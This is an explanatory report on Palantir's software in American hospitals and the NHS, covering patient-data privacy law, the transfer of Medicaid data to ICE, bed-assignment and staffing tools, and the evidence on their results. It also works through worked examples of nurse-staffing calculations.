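The hospital can give a supplier patients' records for work such as billing or managing beds without asking each patient, but the two must first sign a business associate agreement, a contract that sets out what the supplier may do with the records. The hospital must hand over only the minimum the job requires. The supplier must keep the records secure, report breaches to the hospital and, where feasible, return or destroy the records when the contract ends. Regulators can fine the supplier directly if it breaks the rules. A supplier can't lawfully pass a hospital's records to another of its customers just because both use its software.

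HIPAA does not cover the records that a hospital keeps as an employer, such as a nurse's shift preferences, training profile and attendance, even when they are stored on the same platform as patients' records. Protection for these employment records depends on the hospital's contract with Palantir, state law and any union agreement. National Nurses United has complained that HCA and MaineHealth will not disclose how they protect either patients' or workers' data. The complaint about workers' data is stronger than the union has made it, because no equivalent federal privacy law covers them.

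Palantir says that it is a "data processor" for all its customers and that they dictate who has access to data, for what purpose and for how long. It wrote this in a reply to criticism from the British health charity Medact, which published the reply with its own responses (Medact, 2026). "Data processor" is a term from British and European law. The nearest American equivalent is a business associate, which has a similar role. Palantir also said that its engineers can see National Health Service (NHS) data only under the direction of the NHS bodies that control the data, for tasks such as setting up data pipelines and providing product support.

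Palantir's staff also work inside American hospitals. In a notice for a webinar, the company advertised that its engineers "sit on hospital floors" to set up the software. A hospital can control access to its data and still give Palantir's engineers a good deal of it.

Contracts can also give the supplier its own rights to use the data. The campaigners' factsheet quotes a clause in the former NYC Health + Hospitals contract that let Palantir remove identifying details from patients' records and use the result "for purposes other than research". HIPAA allows this if the contract does. Once the supplier has properly de-identified the records, the law's privacy rules no longer apply to them.

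The two groups write that the clause "appears to be a standard clause" in Palantir's contracts, but New York's is the only contract they cite for it. The clause is not evidence that Palantir did what it allowed. Palantir told Medact that it does not use "any customer data in any shape or form for product development". If that is true and covers de-identified records, Palantir does not use the clause for one of its most obvious purposes.

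Someone could work out who the patients are, as campaigners worry, especially from the free-text notes that the New York software scanned. But the clause is a weak basis for fears about deportation, because the usual method of de-identification removes the names, street addresses and telephone numbers that immigration agents need to find a person. The clause raises a stronger question about whether a public hospital should let a company profit from patients' records without their consent.

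MaineHealth's contract is still secret, and Janel Crowley, a nurse and union board member, told Bangor Daily News in May that the hospital company had also refused to say how it was using patient information. In its July statement, MaineHealth said that Palantir does not "own or control" its data, that it follows HIPAA and that the data are "not shared outside of MaineHealth's oversight". These claims could all be true even if the contract has a clause like New York's that lets Palantir use de-identified records.

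### How Medicaid data reached ICE and Palantir

Many protesters fear that information patients give a hospital will reach ICE. ICE and Palantir have both received health data, but the documented source was the federal government rather than a hospital.

In 2025, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicaid at the federal level, signed an agreement to share data with ICE. The agreement covered nearly 80 million patients, according to Fortune (2026). A group of states sued on 1 July. That August, Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the use of data from 20 states for immigration enforcement. Maine was one of them, according to Privacy Daily's *Federal Court Blocks HHS From Using State Medicaid Data for Immigration Enforcement* (2025).

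In December, Chhabria let part of the sharing resume from 6 January 2026. He ruled that the law "clearly authorized" sharing basic biographical, location and contact information, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data*. For the states that had sued, the resumed sharing covered immigrants without lawful status.

On 7 January, CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. ICE then shared the data with Palantir. NPR reported the transfer to Palantir in July, after states described it in a court filing. Federal officials told the states that the data had gone to Palantir through a Microsoft Teams chat and had since been deleted from it. ICE was supposed to delete its own copies, but CMS mistakenly sent it the file again, and a later search found that half a dozen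 ICE users still had the January version. An ICE official would not rule out other copies.

Palantir runs an app for ICE called ELITE, which finds people's addresses. The technology news site 404 Media described it as a map of possible targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the address, in a report quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. 404 Media also reported that ELITE uses Medicaid data.

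Palantir (2026) confirmed some of this in a letter to EFF, writing that ELITE combines data from ICE's parent department with "limited data shared by other departments", and that there may be some sharing between parts of the federal health department and ICE. It said the tool is for finding specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges, not places where many people could be detained. EFF objected that Palantir had not identified a specific legal basis for using Medicaid data. Chhabria's December order provides a legal basis for using basic information about some immigrants, but not for using everything in the January file.

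National Nurses United says that ELITE uses "improperly obtained Medicaid data". There is good evidence that ELITE uses Medicaid data and that Palantir received a file that ICE should not have had, but NPR's account of the filings does not establish that this file went into ELITE. Palantir told NPR that the file had been purged on the government's instructions and that its employees use customers' data only to help integrate and analyse them.

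On 3 September, after the protests, Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE cannot have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the states and the government to work out an agreement on the data of other people in the country lawfully but temporarily.

No public evidence shows data passing from a hospital's Palantir system to ICE. The campaigners' factsheet describes only "a concern" that medical information "could be used for deportations". Palantir wrote to EFF that each customer's copy of its software is "legally, technically, and operationally distinct". Outsiders can't check this for any given hospital, but companies normally sell such software this way. Moving patients' records from a hospital's system to ICE's without authority would also expose Palantir to lawsuits and federal penalties.

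Keeping customers' systems separate does not stop a customer from sharing its own data. CMS chose to send Medicaid records to ICE, and ICE chose to send them to Palantir. Palantir told EFF that its platforms keep a permanent log of everything users do, but a log inside Foundry would not record a file that someone sent through Teams. What MaineHealth and its staff do with a Portland patient's records therefore matters much more to her than whether MaineHealth and ICE buy software from the same company.

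Dropping Palantir also would not close the route that ICE has actually used, which is the government's Medicaid data. The government has a Medicaid patient's address whether her hospital uses Palantir, another supplier or paper. The factsheet warns that some patients, particularly undocumented immigrants, are avoiding care because they fear deportation. A hospital might reassure them by cutting ties with Palantir, but that would not put their Medicaid data out of ICE's reach.

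The NHS uses Palantir's Foundry software to join up data across England, and Medact argues that this would make it easier for a future government to misuse the data. Medact does not allege that Palantir's customers there are sharing data with each other now. The worry applies less strongly to American hospitals, because many separate companies and public bodies hold their records. ICE would have to persuade or legally compel each one to hand records over. HIPAA lets a hospital comply with a court order or a warrant, whichever company makes its software.

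## How the software helps assign beds and move patients

A hospital has to find a suitable bed for every patient it admits. In many American hospitals a bed manager, often a nurse, does this from a central office. Some large hospitals put bed managers, transport staff and others together in a command centre, a single room with shared screens. *The CARE Framework* (Varghese, 2026), a review of command centres that use AI, counts only 68 fully operational ones among 6,093 US hospitals.

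Assigning a bed starts with a request from the emergency department, an operating room or another hospital. The request lists what the patient needs, such as a heart monitor, a unit with a certain specialty, or an isolation room for an infection that could spread. The bed manager compares these needs with the beds that are clean and empty and those that should become free in the next few hours. The manager also needs to know how many nurses each unit has, because a bed can't be used without a nurse to care for the patient.

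Software can gather this information on one screen, forecast which patients will leave and rank the suitable beds. The bed manager then accepts the first suggestion, picks another bed or calls the unit to ask. She may know something that is unlikely to be in any database, such as that the patient in the next bed shouts all night. After she decides, a cleaner prepares the room if necessary, a transport worker brings the patient up, and the nurses hand over care. A delay in any of these steps can hold up the rest. Different companies may supply the software for each step. Tampa General Hospital, for instance, uses a program from the company Enroute to dispatch its transport workers.

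Palantir's developers found that they couldn't treat the job as pure logistics. Jeremy David, one of the leaders of its hospital product, said of nurses and patients in a CNBC interview, "For about two weeks, we tried to treat them like widgets, and we lost." *Palantir poised for big healthcare expansion*, in Becker's Hospital Review, repeated the remark.

### Three patients and three beds

The patients and times in this example are invented. At 4:00 p.m., a hospital has three beds for new patients. A bed in an isolation room and a bed with a heart monitor in a shared room are ready. The third, an ordinary bed in another shared room, is still being cleaned and will be ready at 4:30.

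A woman with a kidney infection needs a bed at 4:00, and any bed will do. The bed manager gives her the isolation room. This leaves the monitored bed free for a man with an irregular heartbeat, who needs it at 4:15. At 5:00 a third patient tests positive for flu. The only bed left is in a shared room, where he could infect his neighbour, so he waits in the emergency department until 6:30 while staff move the woman to the shared room and clean the isolation room for him.

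The man with flu had been in the emergency department since three o'clock, waiting for his test result. If the bed manager had considered him along with the other two, she would have seen that only one arrangement suits all three patients:

| Patient | Needs | Beds filled in order of arrival | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a kidney infection, 4:00 | Any bed | Isolation room at 4:00, then a move | Ordinary bed at 4:30 |
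| Man with an irregular heartbeat, 4:15 | Heart monitor | Monitored bed at 4:15 | Monitored bed at 4:15 |
| Man with flu, 5:00 | Isolation room | Isolation room at 6:30 | Isolation room at 5:00 |
| **Total wait** | | **90 minutes** | **30 minutes** |

The second plan also saves a move, a handover between nurses and an extra round of cleaning.

Keeping the isolation room free is a gamble, though, because nobody knows the result of the flu test at four o'clock. If the test is negative, the woman has waited half an hour unnecessarily. Let *p* be the probability that the man needs isolation. Filling the room at once causes an average of 90 × *p* minutes of waiting, while keeping it free causes 30 minutes whatever the result. Keeping it free is therefore better if *p* is more than one third. This assumes that a minute matters equally for every patient, and a bed manager could reasonably decide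 otherwise if the woman were getting worse.

An experienced bed manager can match three patients to three beds on a whiteboard, because there are only six ways to do it. With ten patients and ten beds there are more than 3.6 million, and software has a clear advantage if its information is correct. Palantir and its customers don't seem to have published how their tools rank beds, so it isn't known how far they weigh all the requests together.

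### Cleveland Clinic's Virtual Command Center

The clinic's description of the system's three modules probably dates from early 2024.

**Hospital 360**, the tool for managing beds, shows the census and forecasts each hospital's capacity. It also tracks how many patients transfer in and how long each waits for a bed assignment. According to Cleveland Clinic, it was in use at four of the system's 23 hospitals: the main campus, Hillcrest, South Pointe and Euclid.

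**Staffing Matrix** runs at the same four hospitals and works with Hospital 360. It shows nurse managers how many registered nurses and support staff each unit has for a shift, a week or a month, including people who have called in sick, picked up an extra shift or floated from elsewhere. It also predicts patient volume, and the clinic says these predictions are more accurate than those from its old staffing models.

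**OR Stewardship** covers operating rooms in the orthopaedic and head and neck departments across Ohio. It shows unused operating time, helps predict cases and suggests ways to use the rooms better. It also estimates capacity in the post-anaesthesia care unit (PACU), where patients wake up after surgery. This affects beds throughout the hospital, because a patient who is ready to leave the PACU but has no bed elsewhere takes up a space the next surgical patient needs.

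The staff quoted by Cleveland Clinic describe using the software to see what is happening and forecast what will happen, and don't describe it acting alone. Meg Duffy, a senior director of staffing, told the clinic that the old process took ad hoc meetings and "multiple phone calls" around the clock. Now managers and a central staffing team look at the same numbers. HealthITAnalytics' *Cleveland Clinic to Improve Hospital Operations Through AI Command Center* adds that the system can give recommendations in real time. None of these accounts describes a patient going to a bed without a person's approval or specifies who has to approve what, and the clinic's chief digital officer did speak of automating "all these decisions".

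### Tampa General's command centre and Hospital Sync

It is harder to tell which of Tampa General's tools are Palantir's, because two companies supply them. The hospital runs a command centre, once called CareComm and now the Care Coordination Center. Tampa General Hospital's *TGH Care Coordination Center* describes it as powered by a partnership with GE Healthcare and "enhanced by" Palantir. Staff use more than 20 applications, called tiles. One shows which beds are available, another tracks each patient's status and needs, and a third identifies what is keeping patients from going home.

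Palantir's role at Tampa General Hospital has grown. It began with narrower jobs, and Palantir's *Tampa General Hospital Keynote* lists placing patients from the post-anaesthesia care unit and staffing clinical teams and cleaners. *How Tampa General is using the same tech as the military*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Scott Arnold, the hospital's chief digital and innovation officer, later said the hospital was moving the command centre itself to Palantir. In June 2025 the hospital reported that it had used Palantir's AI platform to "reimagine" the centre. The centre's own page still gives GE the leading role, so either the move is unfinished or the page is out of date.

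In its 2024 announcement, Tampa General Hospital said that Hospital Sync, the suite built on Palantir's software, would provide "decision-support tools" to help frontline teams judge which patients are eligible for a type of care and who should go first. That implies that staff make the final choice. The campaigners' factsheet, by Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee, is inconsistent on this point. The groups write that Hospital Sync recommends where patients should go, which the hospital's description supports, but their general list of what Palantir does in hospitals starts with "AI deciding which beds patients are placed in."

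### The partnership with TeleTracking

In 2025 Palantir partnered with TeleTracking Technologies, whose software handles admissions, transfers, transport and room cleaning. *From Data to Decisions* (Kersting, 2026) reports that more than 900 hospitals worldwide use TeleTracking's platform. The platform already handles much of the work that follows a bed manager's decision. Palantir adds Foundry, which can combine data about those steps with a hospital's clinical and financial data, and AI that makes recommendations from the combined data.

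The two companies' plans also include specialist appointments. At the conference that Kersting covered, they described software that would detect when a cardiologist had no appointments available for weeks and suggest another who could see the patient the next day. Jonathan Jungck, Palantir's lead architect for US healthcare, said that people remain accountable and that the AI makes recommendations "most of the time," but he didn't name any exceptions.

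It isn't clear whether any hospital uses a joint product from TeleTracking and Palantir, and neither company seems to have named a customer for one. In a sponsored podcast in July 2025, the companies said they were aiming for measurable results within months. By February 2026 their main example was an unnamed health system in Tennessee that had shortened the average stay by a day, but Kersting doesn't say whether it used Palantir's software. A nurse who sees the TeleTracking name on a screen at work therefore can't conclude that her hospital uses Palantir.

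### The complaint about infection rooms

Jennifer Lloyd, a nurse who marched in San Francisco on 30 September, made the most specific complaint about how Palantir's software assigns beds. She told Gazetteer SF that it often puts patients in infection rooms they don't need, leaving none for infectious patients who arrive later.

This is the same problem as in the example above, and it can do real harm. But Lloyd works at Adventist Health Primary Care in San Luis Obispo, and primary care clinics don't normally have inpatient beds. The article quotes her speaking generally about hospitals that use Palantir software and doesn't name one where she saw the errors. Adventist Health also owns a hospital in the city, so she may know its wards or have colleagues there.

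There is no public evidence that Adventist Health uses Palantir to assign beds. The campaigners' factsheet doesn't list it as a customer, though the list is incomplete. The one connection is indirect and concerns payment rather than bed assignment. Adventist Health is a customer of R1, which handles billing and patient intake for hospitals, and R1's *Reimagining the patient experience* advertises that R1 uses Palantir's AI to get healthcare providers paid.

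Lloyd could still be right about other hospitals. For example, software could recommend an isolation room needlessly if a patient's record still carried a warning about an infection from years ago. But a bed manager assigning beds by phone can make the same mistake, and sometimes the isolation room is the only bed left. Nobody can tell whether the software was at fault without knowing what it recommended and whether the bed manager followed the recommendation. Her account is a reason to check the records of hospitals such as Tampa General, but it is not yet evidence of a fault in a particular tool.

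### What hospitals report about their own results

Three American customers have published figures comparing how patients moved through their hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted Palantir's software.

| Hospital | Reported change | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Clinic | 8% more transfers from other hospitals | About three months from March 2023 | Becker's Hospital Review |
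| Tampa General | Time to place patients down 83%; PACU holds down 28%; average sepsis stay down 30% | Unknown; published June 2024 | Tampa General Hospital |
| Nebraska Medicine | One hour less from discharge order to departure; use of the discharge lounge up 2,000% | Under nine months from January 2024 | Medical Design and Development |

Nebraska's one-hour figure is the most useful, because it measures a delay that both patients and nurses would notice. Medical Design and Development gives no starting figure for the discharge lounge, where patients wait for their ride home after leaving their beds, so a 2,000% increase could mean going from one patient a day to 21.

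Tampa General's 83% figure is ambiguous. If it refers to the time staff spend choosing a bed, a task that used to take 30 minutes might now take five, while the patient still waits four hours for the bed to become free. If it refers to the patient's whole wait, the result would be extraordinary. The hospital hasn't explained which, and it was still publishing the figure in 2025.

The hospital also credits its command centre with saving $40 million, eliminating 20,000 excess hospital days and creating the equivalent of 30 more beds. These gains shouldn't be attributed to Palantir, because the centre opened with GE in 2019 and Tampa General began working with Palantir in 2021. Deloitte's *Imagining virtual command center for federal health system* puts the $40 million saving in the centre's first 13 months.

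Even where the dates fit, the software may not be the cause, because hospitals that buy it usually change how people work at the same time. Michigan Medicine's *America doesn’t have enough hospital beds. This could help* reports that at the University of Michigan, which has a command centre, adult stays fell by 8% after adjusting for patient complexity, and the time from discharge order to departure fell by 12%. It attributes the quicker departures to streamlined procedures after the doctor signs the order. The hour saved at Nebraska might have a similar cause. Varghese, who is enthusiastic about command centres, also warns against treating hospitals' figures as proof that the centres caused the improvement.

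### Independent evidence from England

None of these American results seems to have been independently evaluated. England has some independent evaluations, because many NHS hospitals use the Palantir platform and the NHS publishes data on delayed discharges. One tool on the platform, OPTICA, tracks patients who are well enough to leave hospital and the tasks still delaying their discharge. According to Cambridge University Hospitals, an NHS support organisation called NECS built the tool, so Palantir supplies only the platform it runs on.

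NHS England's *Discharge planning (OPTICA)* claims a 14.9% fall in average delay days among patients who stay for more than a week. NHS England's *Digital technology supporting faster discharge in the North East* reports 37% fewer delay days for long-stay patients at one trust (an NHS organisation that runs hospitals), South Tyneside and Sunderland, between February 2023 and February 2024. Both figures are before-and-after comparisons, like the American ones.

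The Health Foundation (2026), a think tank, made a better comparison. It obtained the names of the trusts using OPTICA from NHS England and used public data to compare their delayed discharges with those of trusts that had not adopted it. The number of delay days was very similar in the two groups, and so was the trend. Trusts with OPTICA had been improving slowly before they adopted it and continued to improve at about the same rate. At South Tyneside and Sunderland, discharge performance got markedly worse. The foundation added that OPTICA might still be helpful and have other benefits.

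NHS England says it analysed only long stays because OPTICA is mainly for complex patients. Steve Black, a former NHS data scientist, replied that the tool should be judged on whether it helps hospitals manage all discharges and free up beds, according to Novara Media's *Hospitals See ‘No Notable Improvement’ After Using Palantir Tool* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. NHS England has a point, since an effect on a small group can be too small to see in a total. But long-stay patients probably account for a large share of all delay days, so a 15% fall among them should have some visible effect on the total. NHS England's figure also lacks a comparison with long-stay patients at other trusts.

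In July 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation (2026), which oversees official UK statistics, published its findings on how NHS England presented these figures. NHS England agreed to state on the main page that it "cannot draw conclusions about cause and effect" from them. The regulator did not analyse the data itself, according to a freedom-of-information reply from the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026), so it has not confirmed the Health Foundation's result.

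Two smaller studies are more favourable. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust, used its operating theatres 5.7% more in 2022 than it would have without another tool on the platform, according to NHS England's *Measuring the impact*. Estimating what would have happened without the tool is a stronger design than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the study covers one trust and predates Palantir's 2023 national contract. Imperial College Health Partners, which helped introduce OPTICA in north-west London, estimated in *Real-world results with system-wide potential* that it could save Hillingdon about £63,000 a year (roughly the cost of one experienced nurse), mostly in administration.

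Imperial College London's *FDP Evaluation Strategy* (2026) sets out a three-year independent evaluation of the whole platform, and NHS England has made OPTICA one of its priorities.

OPTICA tracks discharges and doesn't choose beds, so its results can't show whether Cleveland Clinic's or Tampa General's tools work. But they are a good reason not to take those hospitals' percentages at face value. England had a similar percentage, yet a comparison with hospitals that didn't have the software showed no visible benefit.

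### Why faster turnover can mean more work for nurses

If the tools help patients leave sooner, hospitals usually fill the empty beds, which is much of the reason for buying the software. Cleveland Clinic's 8% increase, for example, was in patients arriving from other hospitals. Nurses on a unit can then have more to do even when the number of patients there at any one time stays the same.

A unit's average census equals the number of patients it admits each day multiplied by their average stay in days. In another invented example, a unit averages 24 patients who stay four days on average, so six arrive and six leave each day. If the average stay falls to three days and the unit still averages 24 patients, eight arrive and eight leave each day.

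Admissions and discharges take a lot of nursing time. A nurse has to examine each new patient, review their medicines and start treatment, and before discharge has to teach the patient and family how to manage at home. If an admission takes 90 minutes and a discharge 45, the time the unit spends on them rises from 13.5 hours a day to 18. With five nurses on each twelve-hour shift, the unit still has 120 nursing hours a day, or five hours per patient day. The extra 4.5 hours have to come out of the time spent caring for the unit's other patients.

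The patients are also sicker on average. Shorter stays mostly cut the last day, when a patient needs little beyond meals and a few tablets. The bed then goes to a new patient, whose first day often requires the most care.

On the other hand, nurses in the emergency department spend less time looking after patients who are waiting for a bed upstairs, and better placement avoids moves like the one in the flu example. Moving patients to a discharge lounge for their last hour or two of waiting frees nurses on the unit from looking after them, although a nurse still has to prepare them to go. Cleveland Clinic's managers say that having the numbers on one screen saves them hours, but neither Cleveland Clinic nor Tampa General seems to have published figures on how its bedside nurses' workload changed.

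## How a patient forecast becomes a number of nurses

To turn a forecast of 27 patients into a number of nurses, a hospital has to decide how many patients each nurse should have and how to handle fractions, absences and nights when the forecast is wrong. People make these decisions in advance, and the software applies them.

### The calculation

The invented medical unit described earlier expects 27 patients on a night shift and staffs one nurse for every five patients. The table shows two calculations of how many nurses it needs, the first based only on the number of patients and the second also accounting for acuity. The second calculation assumes that seven of the 27 are ill enough to need one nurse for every three patients, so each of them counts as 5/3 of an ordinary patient.

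| Step | Counting patients alone | Allowing for acuity |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the census | 27 | 27 |
| Adjust for acuity | No change | 20 + (7 × 5/3) = 31.7 |
| Divide by five patients per nurse | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Round up | 6 | 7 |
| Allow for 3% of nurses calling in sick | 6 ÷ 0.97 = 6.2 | 7 ÷ 0.97 = 7.2 |

A plain staffing grid does not weight patients by acuity, and hospitals that do so set the weights in different ways. *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counted a patient who was only waiting for an inpatient bed as a third of a patient. Most English hospitals use the Safer Nursing Care Tool, in which nurses sort patients into five levels, each with a set number of full-time posts per patient. The average patient in the test data for *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital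 Data* (Meredith, Saville and colleagues, 2025) needed 1.64 posts. At that average, a ward with 27 patients would have to employ about 44 full-time nurses and assistants to cover all shifts, holidays and sickness.

Managers who think in hours per patient day do the same calculation in hours. If the unit works 12-hour shifts and has as many nurses by night as by day, the formula is:

nurses per shift = target hours per patient day × census ÷ 24

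A ratio of 1:5 around the clock equals 24 ÷ 5, or 4.8 hours per patient day, and for 27 patients the formula again gives 5.4 nurses, which a hospital that rounds up would staff as six. If a tighter budget lowers the target to 4.4 hours, the formula gives 4.95, or five nurses, so cutting 24 minutes per patient day removes one nurse from each shift. Rounding to the nearest whole number instead of rounding up can have the same effect without changing the target, because 5.4 then becomes five.

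Absences raise a similar problem. *Costs and consequences of using average demand to plan baseline nurse staffing* (Saville, Monks and colleagues, 2020) assumed that 3% of registered nurses would call in sick at short notice, which is the figure used in the table. The unit can't schedule 6.2 nurses, so it has to choose between six and seven. If it schedules six, at least one will be missing on about 17% of nights. If it schedules seven, at least six will turn up on 98% of nights, but on most nights the hospital will pay for a nurse whom the grid doesn't require.

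### What HCA has published about Timpani's forecasts

HCA describes the part of Timpani that builds schedules as a set of rules. The forecasts that go into it seem to come from a different kind of software, since HealthTrust says Timpani "uses machine learning to predict patient volume and staffing needs". Grant Swigart described models on HCA Healthcare's website that cover COVID, flu and other infections, but these may or may not feed Timpani.

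The forecasts also matter after the schedule is finished. Mangesh Patil, HCA's chief analytics officer, said in *The ‘immediate value’ of AI at HCA* (Becker's Hospital Review) that Timpani uses "volume statistics and forecasting" to generate schedules and then offers "intelligent staffing decision support once schedules are posted". A denial that Timpani makes scheduling decisions therefore doesn't address the support it provides for staffing decisions after schedules are posted.

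HCA doesn't seem to have published how accurate the forecasts are, how far ahead they reach or whether they include a margin of error. Nor has it explained who sets the staffing grid that converts a forecast into a number of nurses, how much reserve the grid allows, or whether it adjusts for acuity on ordinary medical units. If Timpani recommended five nurses for a night with 27 patients, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had forecast only 25 patients or had forecast 27 correctly and used a grid that assigns fewer nurses per patient. HCA's data scientists could correct a low forecast, but only whoever controls the grid could change how many nurses it assigns.

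### Twenty-seven patients, give or take three

Suppose the errors in the unit's forecast of 27 patients follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of three patients. The census then falls between 24 and 30 on about two-thirds of shifts. At one nurse to five patients, six nurses can care for 30 patients, one standard deviation above the forecast, so the census exceeds their capacity on about 16% of shifts. With five nurses, who can care for 25 patients, that rises to about 75%. The unit might have only five because one nurse called in sick or because the budget didn't pay for a sixth.

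The last column of this table shows what would happen if the hospital bought software that cut the standard deviation from three patients to two.

| Nurses | Patients they can take at 1:5 | Shifts over capacity, standard deviation 3 | Shifts over capacity, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 75% | 84% |
| 6 | 30 | 16% | 7% |
| 7 | 35 | 0.4% | Almost none |

(A bell curve allows fractions of a patient. Counting only whole patients would lower the 75% to 69% and the 16% to 12%.)

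With six nurses, the better forecast more than halves the number of overloaded shifts. With five, it raises the number, because the hospital can be surer of having about 27 patients, which is too many for five nurses. Going from six nurses to five adds far more overloaded shifts than the better forecast removes.

A hospital can also start from the risk it is willing to take. It adds a reserve to the forecast, equal to the standard deviation multiplied by a number *z*, and staffs for the total. To cover 90% of nights, *z* is 1.28, so the unit plans for 27 + (1.28 × 3), or 30.8 patients, and needs seven nurses. To cover half of nights, *z* is zero and the unit needs six nurses, which leaves a little spare capacity because the number is rounded up. The choice of *z* depends on how the hospital weighs the cost of an idle nurse against the harm of an overloaded one, so it can't be derived from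 the forecast.

The choice of ratio matters just as much. On the leaner 1:6 grid described earlier, the same five nurses could officially care for 30 patients, so the share of shifts counted as over capacity would drop from 75% to 16%.

Forecasts are still worth improving. With a standard deviation of two, the unit could cover 90% of nights by planning for 29.6 patients, which takes six nurses instead of seven. Better forecasting can save money without making nurses busier than the hospital intended, as long as the hospital keeps the same standard of cover.

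### How well hospitals can forecast

Forecasts for a whole hospital can be very accurate. *Forecasting hospital bed occupancy* (Fattouh, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) used 14 years of daily records from the university hospital in Freiburg, Germany, to predict how many beds would be full at midnight. Its fairly simple model combines a long-term trend with weekly and yearly patterns and public holidays. The predictions were off by an average of 3.2% to 3.5%, even 180 days ahead.

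A single unit is much harder to predict because random variation averages out less across fewer patients. The invented unit's standard deviation of three patients is 11% of its 27 patients. Sixteen such units would have 432 patients, and if their errors were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be 3 × √16, or 12 patients, which is less than 3%. Freiburg's accuracy is therefore useful for deciding how many nurses a hospital should employ, but not for predicting how many one ward will need on a given day.

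*Development of a Data-Based Method for Predicting Nursing Workload* (McMahon, Plate and colleagues, 2025) uses about 11 million records of nursing tasks, each with the time it took, to predict the workload of every shift 72 hours ahead on eight wards of the University Hospital of Zürich. Its best model was off by an average of 21%, compared with 28% for assuming that the workload would stay the same. On most of the wards, no more than about half of the patients present at the time of the prediction were still there three days later.

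The Zürich model was weakest at predicting large rises in workload, which are what a staffing office most needs to know about. It caught only 24.5% of rises of six hours or more, the work of roughly one extra nurse. When it did predict a rise, it was right three times in four. An office that relied on the model alone would seldom call in a nurse unnecessarily, but it would be unprepared for most of the busy shifts.

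Waiting longer to make a forecast doesn't always make it much more accurate. In *Nursing Workload Prediction for Upcoming Shifts* (Hasselgård, Stafseth and Kirkevold, 2024), nurses' workload scores on one shift in a Norwegian intensive care unit predicted 55% to 67% of the variation in the next shift's scores, leaving at least a third unexplained only hours ahead. In *Forecasting Surgical Bed Utilization*, the best same-day forecast of surgical beds had a typical error of about 23 beds, compared with 24 for the best forecast made more than two weeks earlier.

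Software can nevertheless do better than people. *Forecasting ward-level bed requirements to aid pandemic resource planning*, a study of COVID-19 wards, compared statistical forecasts with the capacity hospital staff had planned. Planning for the top of the forecast's 95% range was about twice as accurate as the staff's own plans, although this method also included a deliberate reserve.

### Simulations of generous and lean schedules

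A research group at the University of Southampton has tested how much reserve a hospital should schedule. Saville, Peter Griffiths, a professor who studies nurse staffing, and two colleagues built a computer simulation from a year of data on 81 wards in four English hospital trusts. They compared three baselines, or numbers of staff scheduled on each ward before anyone knows how busy the shift will be. The low baseline was 80% of the ward's average need, the standard one was the average, and the high one was enough to meet need on 90% of days. On the invented unit, these would be five, six and seven nurses, rounding up.

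For each shift, the simulation drew a number of patients and their acuity from the ward's real records and removed some staff to account for sickness. If a ward was then more than 15% short, the simulation moved someone from an overstaffed ward if possible, and otherwise hired temporary staff if they were available. They were available between 5% and 45% of the time, as they had been at one of the real hospitals. Saville and colleagues counted a patient's shift as understaffed if the ward was still more than 15% short.

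| Baseline | Scheduled hours per patient day, nurses and assistants | Patient shifts understaffed | Patient shifts overstaffed | Staff cost per patient day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.4 | 65% | 1% | £120 |
| Standard | 6.7 | 32% | 4% | £135 |
| High | 7.3 | 21% | 10% | £142 |

Floating hardly helped, because a ward can lend a nurse only if it has one to spare, and wards with low baselines almost never did. Floated staff worked less than 1% of all hours under any baseline. The low baseline saved money mostly by leaving shifts unfilled. When the researchers assumed that a hospital could always find temporary staff, understaffing under the low baseline fell to 17% of patient shifts, but the cost rose to £145. Under the same assumption, the standard baseline cost only £2 more and left 8% of patient shifts understaffed.

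A second paper, *Beyond ratios* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2021), added the cost of longer stays and an estimate of deaths for three of the four trusts. With temporary staff as scarce as in reality, moving from the low baseline to the standard one cost £13,117 per life saved, after subtracting the value of shorter stays. Moving from the standard baseline to the high one cost £8,653. These figures depend heavily on the estimated risk from low staffing, which the team took from an earlier study at one of the hospitals. Using the low end of that study's range would raise the £8,653 figure by more than £18,000.

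The results are strong evidence against planning to run short and fill the gaps later, at least where extra staff are hard to find. They can be very hard to find in American hospitals, though this varies. Indiana University Health, which runs 16 hospitals, first tried deciding at about five in the morning which nurses to send to another hospital that day. *Dynamic Redeployment of Nurses Across Hospitals* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that hardly any nurses took part, and that the company switched to giving them two weeks' notice.

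The simulations show that a company could install excellent software, float its nurses intelligently and still leave most shifts understaffed if its baseline schedule had too few nurses. They don't show that HCA uses such a low baseline.

### Machine-learning forecasts put to work

Hu and colleagues tested their staffing system in an American emergency department with about 90,000 visits a year, whereas many studies of such software evaluate only the forecast. The system set a basic number of nurses six weeks ahead and then, each morning, recommended how many extra nurses to call in for the next day. Its forecasts of patient numbers were off by an average of 13.4% six weeks ahead and 12.1% a day ahead. More elaborate machine-learning methods did no better than linear regression, a standard statistical technique, at the day-ahead forecast.

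The researchers compared 57 days of ordinary staffing in 2022 with the 69 days that followed under the new system. After they adjusted for patient numbers and other differences, nursing cost $162 less per hour, or about $1.4 million less over a year. The average wait rose from about 29 minutes to 33, and the length of patients' stays in the department didn't change significantly.

Much of the saving in Hu and colleagues' study may have come from having fewer nurses on duty, though they credit the system with matching nurses to patients more efficiently. The department averaged about 21 nurses at any given time before the change and 18.6 after it, 3.5 fewer than the system recommended. Had managers followed the recommendations, they would have had about 22 nurses, one more than before. They reported following the recommendations on only 17% of day shifts, and on 41% they couldn't find enough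 nurses. The study also had no comparable department to show whether costs would have fallen anyway.

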